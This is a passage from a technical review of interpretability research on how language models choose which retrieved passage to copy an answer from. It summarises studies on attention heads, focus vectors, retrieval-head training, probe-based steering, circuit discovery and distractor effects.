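Changing where a head reads keeps its ability to copy. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 2,650 questions, each with 20 Wikipedia passages, one of which contained the answer. They selected heads using half of the questions and tested on the other half.

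The model's 672 heads were ranked by how much attention each gave the right passage while the model wrote its answer. When the answer was right, the top head gave that passage 0.29 of its attention, and no other passage got more than 0.13 on average. On questions that the model got wrong but could answer from the right passage alone, the head gave the right passage 0.11 and the most-attended other passage 0.20. The next four heads showed the same pattern.

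To test whether attention makes a difference, Zhu and colleagues rescaled it. If a head gives the right passage a total of $\pi$, they changed this total to

$$\pi' = \pi^{\tau}$$

and adjusted the rest so that all the weights still added up to one. With $\tau = 0.1$, a share of 0.2 becomes 0.85. Doing this to the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. With a $\tau$ above 1, which takes attention away from the right passage, accuracy fell as low as 32%, close to the 27.6% without that passage. Boosting fewer than 20 random heads, with a weaker setting of $\tau = 0.3$, raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

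This is strong evidence that a few heads' attention can determine whether the model uses the right passage. But the method requires a label identifying the right passage, so it can't serve as a repair in practice. The attention calibration by Hsieh and colleagues doesn't need this label.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version that needs no label. For each head, they learned two vectors, $d_Q$ and $d_K$, and added them to every query and key:

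$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(q_i + \alpha d_Q)\cdot(k_j + \alpha d_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. They trained the vectors to increase attention to the right passage in prompts that contained no other passage, so the training did not cover choosing between competing passages. With the top 20 heads and $\alpha = 0.3$, accuracy on the 20-passage questions rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. At $\alpha = 1$ it fell to 45.8%, as irrelevant passages came to receive as much attention as the right one.

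Multiplying out the formula shows that, apart from effects of position, the only new term that differs between passages is $\alpha\, d_Q \cdot k_j$. In these prompts the passages come before the question, so $k_j$ contains no information about the question. The vectors can make a head attend more to passages in general, or to certain kinds of words, but they can't by themselves make it prefer whichever passage the question is about, such as the Alder passage for a question about the Alder Bridge. Any such preference has to come from the head's existing match between query and key, or from changes in earlier heads. Consistent with this, most of the extra attention on the right passage came from the attention sink, not from the other passages.

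The gains didn't carry over reliably to new tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested five models on the HELMET benchmark, using vectors trained on the Wikipedia questions. On questions with retrieved passages, in prompts of 32,000 tokens, the vectors lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 63.0 to 62.1 or 60.3, depending on the number of heads, and raised that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.7 to at most 58.8. On a needle test with several keys, Qwen improved from 48% to 63% in prompts of 64,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues report that 34 of 48 combinations of model and task type improved with some setting, but this count includes settings that reduced attention to the passages. With several settings to choose from, some would beat the original model by chance.

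### Training the retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki changed the model's weights instead of intervening while it ran. They created an impaired version by switching off the model's retrieval heads, 40 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had both versions answer the same requests. They then trained the original model to prefer its own answers to the impaired version's. The requests came from ordinary conversations and averaged only 64 tokens.

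To check whether the retrieval heads mattered, they repeated the training with other sources of worse answers. The table gives Llama's HELMET scores in prompts of 128,000 tokens:

| Source of the worse answers | Average over all tasks | Questions with retrieved passages | Ranking passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4 | 58.6 | 13.7 |
| Retrieval heads off | 48.7 | 59.7 | 18.2 |
| Random heads off | 47.0 | 59.3 | 10.8 |
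| Smaller model | 47.5 | 60.8 | 13.4 |

Targeting retrieval heads gave the best average, and only this method improved passage ranking. But on questions with retrieved passages, the task closest to the bridge problem, it gained only 1.1 points, less than training against a smaller model's answers. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose by 0.9 points at this length, slightly less than with random heads. Two versions of Olmo-3-7B gained about half a point on prompts of 64,000 tokens. Ma and Okazaki suggest that the training works best when retrieval is concentrated in a few heads, as in Llama.

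The method does well on the benchmark even though it was tuned on unrelated conversations. Side effects on general tests were mostly small. Llama's score on a programming test fell from 0.71 to 0.68, for example, while its score on a science test rose from 0.25 to 0.33.

Training also raised retrieval scores by an average of 0.051 in the heads that the researchers had switched off, and hardly changed them in the other heads. But a higher retrieval score doesn't mean that a head is better at choosing between Marta and Tomas, and the researchers didn't count how often the models answered from the wrong passage.

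### Steering toward a probe's reading

Ravulapalli and colleagues come closest to testing the bridge problem directly, because their models must copy one of several words that are all in the prompt. For the probe test on lists of eight pairs, they trained the probe on one set of prompts, used a second set to choose which layer to read, and tested the probe on a third.

The 16 models had 410 million to 14 billion parameters. On errors, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.196 above the 0.125 expected by chance, with a 95% interval of 0.101 to 0.296. Accuracy varied widely between models, with the probe finding the right word in 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors but only 8% of Pythia-410M's. In the control that changed only the question, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.371 above chance.

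They then used the probe to correct the model. If $e$ is the word the model would answer and $\hat{c}$ is the word the probe reads, they changed the state $h$ at the answer position to

$$h' = h + \alpha \,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average state for prompts whose right answer is $c$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. In the bridge prompt, if the model is about to answer "Tomas" and the probe reads "Marta", this moves the state from the average for Tomas toward the average for Marta. If the probe agrees with the model, nothing changes.

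The steering test used a different version of the task, with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like text. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.066 to 0.280. The last column shows how many errors the same method corrected when the researchers gave it the right answer instead of the probe's reading:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected, given the right answer |
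|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% → 75% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% → 69% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% → 76% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% → 47% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% → 42% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% → 29% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% → 91% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% → 90% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

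Steering in a random direction by the same amount corrected only 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction mattered. But steering in the intended direction kept only 64% to 97% of right answers correct. In Qwen2.5-14B, it corrected half the errors but raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, because it made almost as many right answers wrong.

The last column helps show what limits the method. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering works when it has the right target, so the probe's mistakes are the main problem. In DeepSeek-Coder, steering corrects only 18% of errors even with the right target, so changing the state at this layer has little influence on the answer.

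Steering transferred poorly in a separate re-implementation, which used a fixed layer instead of tuning it for each model. In four Pythia models, it corrected 25% to 59% of errors, compared with 7% to 14% for a random direction. In four models from other families, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, it corrected at most 19%. Even when given the right answer, it corrected only 13% to 38% of errors in these models.

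The researchers tested one part of the method on new material, the use of the probe's disagreement with the model as a warning that an answer is wrong. With the probe fixed, this warning still beat the model's own confidence in all six models tested, whether they changed the vocabulary, the style of the filler or its length. But on the original task, it wasn't clearly better than the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities, which can be measured without a probe.

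They also put the probe's reading into the prompt as text, just before the question. Accuracy rose by 0.205 on average across six models, although it fell by 0.053 in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. In DeepSeek-Coder it rose from 28% to 69%, which is hard to explain because the probe had found the right word in only 14% of that model's errors on what should be the same task. The researchers didn't keep the individual answers from this experiment, so no one can check them.

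The method also needs an average state for every possible answer, so it can't steer toward a bridge designer whose name was missing from its training prompts. The probe stayed close to chance on errors when a later instruction had changed one of the pairs, so it might find no useful signal if a later passage corrected the name of the Alder Bridge's designer.

### Results by type of repair

| Repair | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Prompts it wasn't tuned on |
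|---|---|---|---|
| Removing memory or context heads (Jin and colleagues) | Answers from memory rose from 50% to 94%; recall with five passages rose by 6.2% | Not measured | Worked on other relations, usually less well |
| Removing shared entrainment heads (Liu and Chu) | Accuracy with a planted sentence rose by 3.8 points | Accuracy without the sentence fell by 2.3 points | Not tested on new relations |
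| Removing 80 entrainment heads (Zheng and Shi) | Right answer's lead grew; corrected answers not counted | Mixed set preserved factual recall but weakened some learning from the prompt | Worked on unrelated relations, with smaller gains |
| Boosting attention to the labelled passage (Zhu and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 59% to 92% | Not reported separately | Needs to know the right passage |
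| Adding learned focus vectors (Zhu and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 59% to 67% | Not reported separately | Mixed results on HELMET |
| Training retrieval heads (Ma and Okazaki) | Llama gained 1.1 points on questions with retrieved passages | General abilities mostly unchanged | Worked on unrelated tasks, with small gains in most models |
| Steering toward a probe's reading (Ravulapalli and colleagues) | Corrected 10% to 67% | Kept 64% to 97% | Weak outside Pythia with a fixed layer |

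## Tests on real documents and free-form text

Several of the repairs worked less well on prompts unlike those used to design them. Real documents differ even more in their wording, length and number of names. Whether circuits found with template prompts matter in practice depends partly on how often retrieved passages mislead a model.

### How often distracting passages cause errors

Amiraz and colleagues measured this on NaturalQuestions, the set of Google questions that Liu and colleagues also used. They first gave the model a question with a single irrelevant passage, and told it to abstain if the passage didn't contain the answer. They scored the passage by how likely the model was to answer anyway:

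$$\text{distracting effect} = 1 - P(\text{abstain})$$

A passage above 0.8 counted as hard and one below 0.2 as weak. They then put one such passage next to the right one and averaged accuracy over both orders:

| Model | Accuracy with right passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
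| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Adding a single hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, leaving the models wrong on 25% to 33% of questions. Amiraz and colleagues did not count how many answers came from the distracting passage, but under this scoring the share cannot exceed those error rates. It could be much lower, because the models were already wrong on 16% to 22% of questions with only the right passage, and some of the new errors may be refusals or invented names.

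In the one example they give, Falcon-3-3B had to name the film that features the song "On the Road Again". The answer in the right passage was *Honeysuckle Rose*. The model instead answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when given a hard distractor about many people wrongly believing that the song first appeared in that film. It answered correctly when given a weak distractor about two films featuring other songs by the same singer.

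Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write four kinds of distracting passage, and those on a related topic distracted least on average. These are the ones that resemble the Birch passage, because they answer the same kind of question about something else. A wrong answer to the same question seems to mislead models more, even in a sentence that denies it. This fits Liu's finding that a second code for the same key caused most of the loss in performance. Highly ranked search results also distract strongly, but they could be of either kind.

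Harder questions produce more errors. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 667 questions that require combining several passages, and mixed supporting passages with distracting ones. The model got 43.5% of them wrong, but again the score doesn't separate errors by source passage. *MUDDLE* (2026) uses whole documents instead of short passages, surrounding the relevant document with others that resemble it.

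The available counts are small. In the test that hid a fact in a novel, all six of GPT-4o's errors came from rival sentences, and 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures named a wrong entity from the right passage. Neither figure measures how often a deployed search system answers with an entity from the wrong passage.

### Circuits for answering from a paragraph

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, searched for circuits using freely written contexts instead of a template. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write a context for each of 1,000 factual questions, then made two altered sets. In one, they replaced the answer with a similar name, for example placing the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle. A model that answers "New York" must have used the context. In the other, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model had to answer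 from memory.

Some of these contexts are much less regular than the bridge sentences. One describes Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, and places it in Africa. The word "Africa" appears two sentences after the last use of the mountain's name, in a sentence that refers to the mountain only as "it".

To find the circuits, Basu and colleagues used path patching at the answer position, with a second prompt about a different subject and answer, such as Big Sur in California. With $P_{\text{patched}}$ for the original answer's probability after they patched one component's direct effect, that component's score was

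$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}_i)\big)$$

The researchers ranked the components and added them to a group one at a time until the group's score passed a threshold. A score of 0.95 means the original answer keeps only 5% of the probability on average.

In Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, about ten heads were enough to score above 0.95 when the model answered from the context. Answers from memory required more than 30 heads and relied more on MLPs. Basu and colleagues conclude that the models use different circuits for the two kinds of answer, but the circuits partly overlap. Of the 14 context heads they list for Llama-3-8B, six are also among the roughly 80 memory heads, compared with about one expected by chance.

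Removing the context circuit from Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy from 84% to 12% on NQ-Swap, a set of real questions whose passages contain altered answers. The circuit contained nearly the same attention heads whether the questions were about countries, capitals or languages.

A few of the context heads attend sharply to the answer in the text, and Basu and colleagues used one of them to identify the source of an answer. As the model generates each token, their method, AttnAttrib, picks the span of text this head attends to most, which requires no extra run of the model. On NaturalQuestions, NQ-Swap and HotpotQA, it beat asking the model to cite its source, searching for the most similar sentence, and tracing gradients back to the input.

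Source attribution was far from perfect on questions that combine several facts. For Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and spurious sources, was 0.59 for one-step questions and 0.51 for two-step questions. It fell to 0.14 when the answer was only "yes" or "no", and rose to 0.48 when the model also wrote out supporting words. Llama-3-70B contains a similar head, which stayed reliable in longer contexts.

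Such a head could help researchers count wrong-passage answers. If a model names Tomas and the head attends to the Birch passage, the name probably came from that passage. But the head still attended to the dash in the context when the models answered from memory, so its attention alone doesn't prove where an answer came from.

Basu and colleagues also steered the models toward the context. Multiplying the highest attention scores in three layers by ten made the models answer from the context in 92% of the prompts they had previously answered from memory. Removing the main memory MLPs had the same effect in 68%. More practically, they added a hint to the prompt, consisting of the text the attribution head had picked. This raised accuracy by up to 9% on the real datasets, but if the head had picked the Birch passage, the hint would reinforce the mistake.

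None of the prompts used to find the circuits deliberately includes a second entity of the same type as the answer. Each has one context, and the alternative to "New York" is a remembered "Seattle" rather than another city in the text. The real datasets may include such entities by chance, but the results don't report those cases separately. The analysis also focuses on heads that write the answer. Basu and colleagues looked briefly for the components that feed those heads, found no use for them in attribution or steering, and left them for future work. Those earlier components may direct the copying heads to Marta or to Tomas.

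### The bridges as encyclopedia paragraphs

A more realistic version of the bridge prompt could contain these two paragraphs:

> The Alder Bridge is a road bridge that opened in 1931. The city first approached Paul Ostrow, but he withdrew, and Marta Klein took over the commission. Klein's plans called for a single steel arch.

> The Birch Bridge replaced a ferry in 1954. Tomas Reyes, who had been Klein's assistant on the Alder Bridge, designed it. He reused her arch at half the scale, and the city later named a riverside park after him.

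The question is "Who drew up the plans for the Alder Bridge?" A person can answer it easily, but almost every feature that made the template convenient has gone:

| Change | Example | What it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Names of several tokens | "Marta Klein" becomes "Klein" | Token-by-token copying, and scores that use one token per name |
| Pronouns | "He reused her arch" | Binding, because the link to a person must pass through "he" or "her" |
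| Paraphrase | "drew up the plans" and "took over the commission" | Induction heads that match the preceding words |
| Repeated mentions | "Alder Bridge" appears in both paragraphs | The lexical mechanism, because "Alder" now occurs near "Reyes" as well |
| Unequal lengths | The paragraphs differ in length and number of names | The positional mechanism, and attention shares that depend on the number of tokens |

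The repeated mention may be the most harmful change. The lexical mechanism retrieves the name stated with "Alder", but here two names are stated with it, and one is wrong. Repetition can also help, since Klein's name appears three times and Reyes's only once. If the second paragraph had discussed Reyes at length, repetition would favor Reyes instead.

Position also becomes ambiguous, because Klein is the second person in the prompt but the designer of the first bridge. A model that counted people could answer "Paul Ostrow", which would be a mistake within the target passage rather than an answer from the wrong passage.

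Paraphrase and longer names are less of a problem for some mechanisms, because lookbacks match abstract tags instead of words and concept induction heads can carry a whole name at once. The Vinson Massif context shows that a model can connect a name to an answer two sentences later, at least when no competing entity is nearby. Distance alone may matter less than the content in between. Weakening the lexical signal in long lists took a great deal of filler, and filler hardly changed accuracy on Karim and colleagues' more natural task.

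The paragraphs also lack the token-by-token alignment that suits activation patching. They don't even mention the bridge and the designer in the same order relative to the other names.

### Methods for prompts that vary

Researchers have begun to relax the need for prompts to align token by token. Automatic searches for circuits usually score each connection between components and add the scores over all token positions, so a connection that contributes 100 at one position and −100 at another appears useless. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that this cancellation matters even for the store sentences about Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, about 17% of the top 1% of connections changed when scores could no longer cancel, compared with 4% between different samples of prompts.

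Their method scores each position separately. To combine prompts of different lengths, it uses a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains. In sentences about how long something lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both carry the label "subject", although one is longer. If $g_x(e')$ is the importance of a connection between two tokens in prompt $x$, the importance of the corresponding connection $e$ between two spans is

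$$g(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and $f_x(e)$ contains all the token-level connections between those spans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write the schemas and label the prompts. With information about which tokens mattered to the model under study, its schemas worked about as well as human ones.

Haklay and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on three tasks. Circuits that distinguished positions reproduced the models' answers with far fewer connections than circuits that didn't. One task resembles a natural wrong choice between two entities. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" refers to the doctor, but a model that follows the stereotype picks the nurse. The researchers chose cases that Llama-3-8B got wrong. However, both candidates are in the same sentence, and the stereotype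 favors one of them in a way that the invented bridges don't.

The method still requires every example to have the same spans in the same order. A researcher could pool paragraphs that all give the bridge, then the year, then the designer, but could not add paragraphs that give them in a different order. None of the three tasks has several passages.

Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, avoid pooling altogether and look for the circuit behind a single answer. They measure how closely a circuit $C$ reproduces the full model $M$ on a prompt $q$, compared with a corrupted prompt $q'$ that lacks the key information:

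$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

Here $L$ is a measure of performance, such as the right option's lead over the others. If the model scores 0.8 on the original prompt and 0.2 on the corrupted prompt, a circuit that scores 0.56 has an NDF of 0.6. On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an average NDF of about 0.6.

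Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit computed from a prompt could fail to reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, while one computed from a paraphrase succeeded. Their method therefore computes a circuit from the original and from each of up to nine paraphrases, then keeps the best. Choosing the best of up to ten favours circuits that match by chance, but the candidates do share some connections. For one sentence about a store, 66 connections appeared in every circuit they compared, each limited to 500 connections. The method could be applied to the one prompt in which a model names Tomas, although Wu and Barez did not test prompts with several passages.

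Guo and colleagues traced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to questions that came with several passages by building attribution graphs. Each node in a graph is the model's state at one token and layer, and each connection estimates how much one state contributes to another on the way to the answer. For three datasets, they compared the graphs of 500 right answers with those of 500 wrong ones. The graphs for right answers had longer chains and more connections, and no single node dominated them. On MuSiQue, one of the datasets, layers 8 to 18 contributed more to right answers, and earlier layers contributed more to wrong ones.

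On the 667 questions with mixed passages, right answers had stronger connections among the question's own tokens, especially in layers 0 to 7, while wrong answers had stronger connections from the question to answer words that came from the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model selects superficially matching text before it has fully processed the question.

They tested this by multiplying attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and halving attention to the retrieved text in the early layers. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the words the model was writing. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. They compared the modified model only with the unmodified one, on the same 667 questions whose analysis had led to the changes, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. The analysis also puts all answer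 words from the retrieved text in one group, which would include both "Marta" and "Tomas", so the graphs can't show whether an answer came from the right passage or the wrong one.

Attribution graphs of this kind hold attention fixed. They can show that "Tomas" contributed to the answer but not why a head attended to that name. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They split the internal state at each token into features, learned directions that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Apart from bias and error terms, an attention score is then a sum over pairs of features:

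$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_b$$

Here $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at the attending position $i$, $f_b(j)$ is the strength of feature $b$ at a position $j$ it may attend to, and $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the features' directions. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the heads that retrieved "Sally" combined a preference for names in general with one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" for those heads, the model predicted common aunts' names instead. Suppose heads combine preferences similarly in the bridge prompt, so that a match on "designer's name" adds 3 to the scores of both Marta and Tomas, and a match on "Alder Bridge" adds 2 to Marta's alone. Marta then gets $e^2$, or about seven, times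 as much attention as Tomas. Without the second match, the two names get equal attention, which could explain the error.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to explain how a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Heads at the answer position attended to a "correct answer" feature on the option with 1945. Weakening that feature and adding it to another option could change the model's answer. But the model could choose among these options using facts from training, and it has no such facts about an invented bridge. The researchers leave for later how the model binds entities and what happens when a text mentions several aunts. They also can't yet explain automatically why a head attended more to one position than another, which is the comparison needed in the Marta and Tomas example.

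These studies don't cover the most capable current systems. The largest open model tested is Llama-3-70B, from 2024, and the newest model is Qwen3-8B, from 2025, which Guo and colleagues used in additional tests.

### Shared parts and changing circuits

Templates let researchers change one detail at a time, and one view is that they isolate parts that models use everywhere, including in messier text. Basu and colleagues' results support this view, since removing the heads they found on generated contexts ruined accuracy on real questions. Further support comes from Zheng and Shi, who found a core of entrainment heads shared across relations, and from Wu and Barez, who found connections present in every variant of a circuit.

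The opposing view is that a circuit's faithfulness on one template is weak evidence of its faithfulness on another. Adding one sentence to the store prompts made the S-inhibition heads attend to a name the original analysis hadn't covered. Haklay and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the human-written schema for these sentences, based on earlier work with GPT-2 small, gave slightly less faithful circuits than an automatically written one. The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because Wu and Barez attribute the failures mainly to noise in the importance scores. The failures may therefore reflect the search method more than any change in how the model works.

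Both views can be right about different steps. The evidence for shared parts is strongest for the heads that copy a name to the output. A model has to copy the name whether it comes from a template or an encyclopedia, so removing these heads should hurt performance on almost any text. The drop from 84% to 12% shows that the model needs these heads for right answers, but not that they cause wrong ones. The choice between Marta and Tomas depends on the part of the circuit that directs these heads, which is also the part that changes in wording and order are most likely to disturb. The detailed causal evidence for that part still comes mainly from templates.
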